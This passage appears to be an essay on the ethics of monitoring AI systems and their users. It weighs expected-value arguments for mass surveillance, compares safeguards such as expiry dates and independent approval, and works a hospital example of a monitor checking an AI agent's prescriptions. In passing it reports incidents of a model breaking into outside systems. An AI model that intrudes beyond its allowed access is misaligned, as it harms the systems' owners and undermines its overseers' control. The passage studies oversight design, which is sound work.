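Suppose that reading the conversations of 100 million users does one unit of harm to each of them, and that an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, with each death counting as a million units. The rule would then support reading every conversation if doing so had more than one chance in 80 million of preventing the catastrophe. If the intrusion were a thousand times worse, the threshold would still be only one in 80,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 80 million from one in 80 billion, so the conclusion depends on a guess.

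Philosophers call a similar argument "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but the stranger can always increase the reward until it seems to outweigh your doubt.

The same arithmetic can also count against surveillance. A system that reads everyone's conversations might help a future dictator hold power indefinitely, and a criminal might take over an override channel that reaches every agent. If these disasters are as bad and as likely as the one the system might prevent, they cancel out its benefit. But all the probabilities are guesses, so the calculation can do little to settle whether the surveillance is wrong.

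The objection is weaker against close monitoring of developers' tests. The case for that monitoring does not depend on tiny probabilities, since nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, and the intrusion on outsiders is usually small. The objection is much stronger against proposals to monitor every user in case one of them causes a catastrophe.

The table compares five ways to limit the argument.

| Reply | How it limits the argument | What it gives up |
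|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Some intrusions are forbidden, whatever the benefit | The rare case in which crossing a limit would have prevented a disaster |
| Minimum evidence | A danger counts only if there is specific evidence for it | Early protection against a new kind of danger |
| Necessity | The authority must use the mildest measure that works | Time spent comparing alternatives, and any small extra benefit of a harsher one |
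| Expiry dates | The measure ends unless someone justifies it again | Continuous protection, and some slow patterns in the records |
| Independent approval | Someone with no stake in the measure must agree to it | Speed and some secrecy |

Only fixed limits and a minimum standard of evidence prevent officials from deciding the matter by the multiplication alone. A necessity test does not limit monitoring if reading everything is the only way to reduce the danger. An official who accepts the calculation will renew the measure each time it expires, and an independent body that accepts the calculation will approve it.

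Fixed limits are the most reliable protection, but they are the hardest to defend in extreme cases. Few people would let a city be destroyed to keep one message private. A fixed limit is easier to defend if it covers only a narrow class of very serious intrusions. For example, the EU Court of Justice bars authorities from having general access to the content of communications but still allows them to read a suspect's messages.

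A minimum standard of evidence for monitoring might require a documented incident, a test that reproduces the danger, or a detailed account, which outside experts can check, of how the danger could arise. But the first clear evidence may be the first incident. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not indicate misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. If it had to wait for proof before monitoring its own tests, it would start too late. The standard should therefore be low for monitoring that affects almost nobody's privacy and rise with the intrusion on outsiders.

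Developers should have to show that the risk from their training is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that they should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training by reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This requirement is compatible with a separate burden of proof on anyone who wants to monitor the public, who would have to show that the danger is real and that the monitoring would reduce it.

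Expiry dates suit powers to monitor users, which could otherwise outlast the emergency that justified them, but they suit test records less well. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic could not have discovered this if it had deleted all test records after six months. A developer can usually keep test records about invented people for years without harming anyone's privacy, but keeping customers' conversations that long would be excessive.

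Independent approval depends on the body's access and expertise. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents. This shows that outsiders can examine confidential records, but METR's agreement with the company to review past events does not give it the power to refuse a new form of surveillance. A public body could have that power, although Gardhouse and colleagues find that regulators lack suitable tools to oversee agents and intervene. In an emergency, the body could approve a measure after it had begun, provided that the measure ended at once if the body refused.

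The best safeguards for large-scale monitoring of users are probably a high standard of evidence, a search for milder measures, a short expiry date and independent approval. Some real dangers would still go undetected, and defenders of privacy should admit this. Most of the people whom surveillance exposes have done nothing wrong, which its defenders should also acknowledge.

### Medicine orders in a hospital

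Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to turn doctors' prescriptions into orders for its pharmacy. The agent may order the wrong dose, and once a patient has received the drug, stopping the agent will not help. But a monitor that checks the agent's work may need to read about the patient's other illnesses. The hospital could rank its values in three ways.

If preventing physical harm comes first, privacy and personal choice matter only when two measures are equally safe. In that case, the monitor reads every patient's full notes, including psychiatric notes, and holds any order that looks doubtful.

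If rights come first, the hospital pursues safety only within fixed limits on intrusion. The monitor has access to the dose, the patient's other medicines and any allergies. Only the patient's care team may read the notes, and patients can refuse further checks that protect only themselves.

When safety is weighed against privacy and agency case by case, the monitor starts with the same limited information, and a pharmacist decides whether a particular order justifies opening the notes or delaying the medicine.

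The table gives invented results for 1,000 orders, 10 of which contain a dangerous error. In this example, every missed error causes serious harm, and so does one in 50 delays to a correct order.

| Approach | Orders held | Errors caught | Correct orders delayed | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 200 | 9 | 191 | 1 from errors + 3.8 from delays = 4.8 |
| Rights first | 40 | 6 | 34 | 4 from errors + 0.7 from delays = 4.7 |
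| Case by case | 70 | 8 | 62 | 2 from errors + 1.2 from delays = 3.2 |

On these figures, "safety first" catches the most errors but does the most harm, because it delays so many correct orders. If only one delay in 500 did serious harm, it would be the safest approach, with about 1.4 serious harms, compared with 2.1 for case by case and 4.1 for rights first. A hospital that puts safety first still has to count the harm its safeguards do. It should also consider whether patients who know that software reads all their notes will hide a psychiatric illness or drug use, which could make their prescriptions more dangerous.

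Putting rights first gives patients and staff clear limits that a frightened manager cannot easily remove, but it does not settle conflicts between rights. Patients have a right to safe treatment as well as to privacy, and one patient's choice can affect another. A patient who refuses a check on their own dose mainly risks their own health, but should not be able to block a check for stolen opioids.

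The case-by-case approach can account for how urgent a medicine is and how much the notes would reveal. But it depends heavily on the pharmacist, who may judge differently at three in the morning than at noon. It is also the approach most vulnerable to the small-probability argument, because someone can always describe a disaster that one more look at the notes might prevent.

The hospital could combine parts of all three. It could let only the care team open psychiatric notes and require them to record a reason each time. It could require a pharmacist to approve every order for a short list of dangerous drugs, however reliable the agent has been. For other medicines, the pharmacist could decide which doubtful orders to hold. The agent could earn permission to restock routine supplies without approval.

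The hospital would also need a different emergency stop from OpenAI's. If Control Room fails, it stops the models' output until it works again, which is sensible for research. A hospital that stopped all medicine orders whenever its monitor failed could leave a patient with a severe infection waiting for antibiotics. The hospital's emergency stop should hand unfinished orders to the pharmacists, who would need a list they could read without the agent and enough practice to place the orders themselves.
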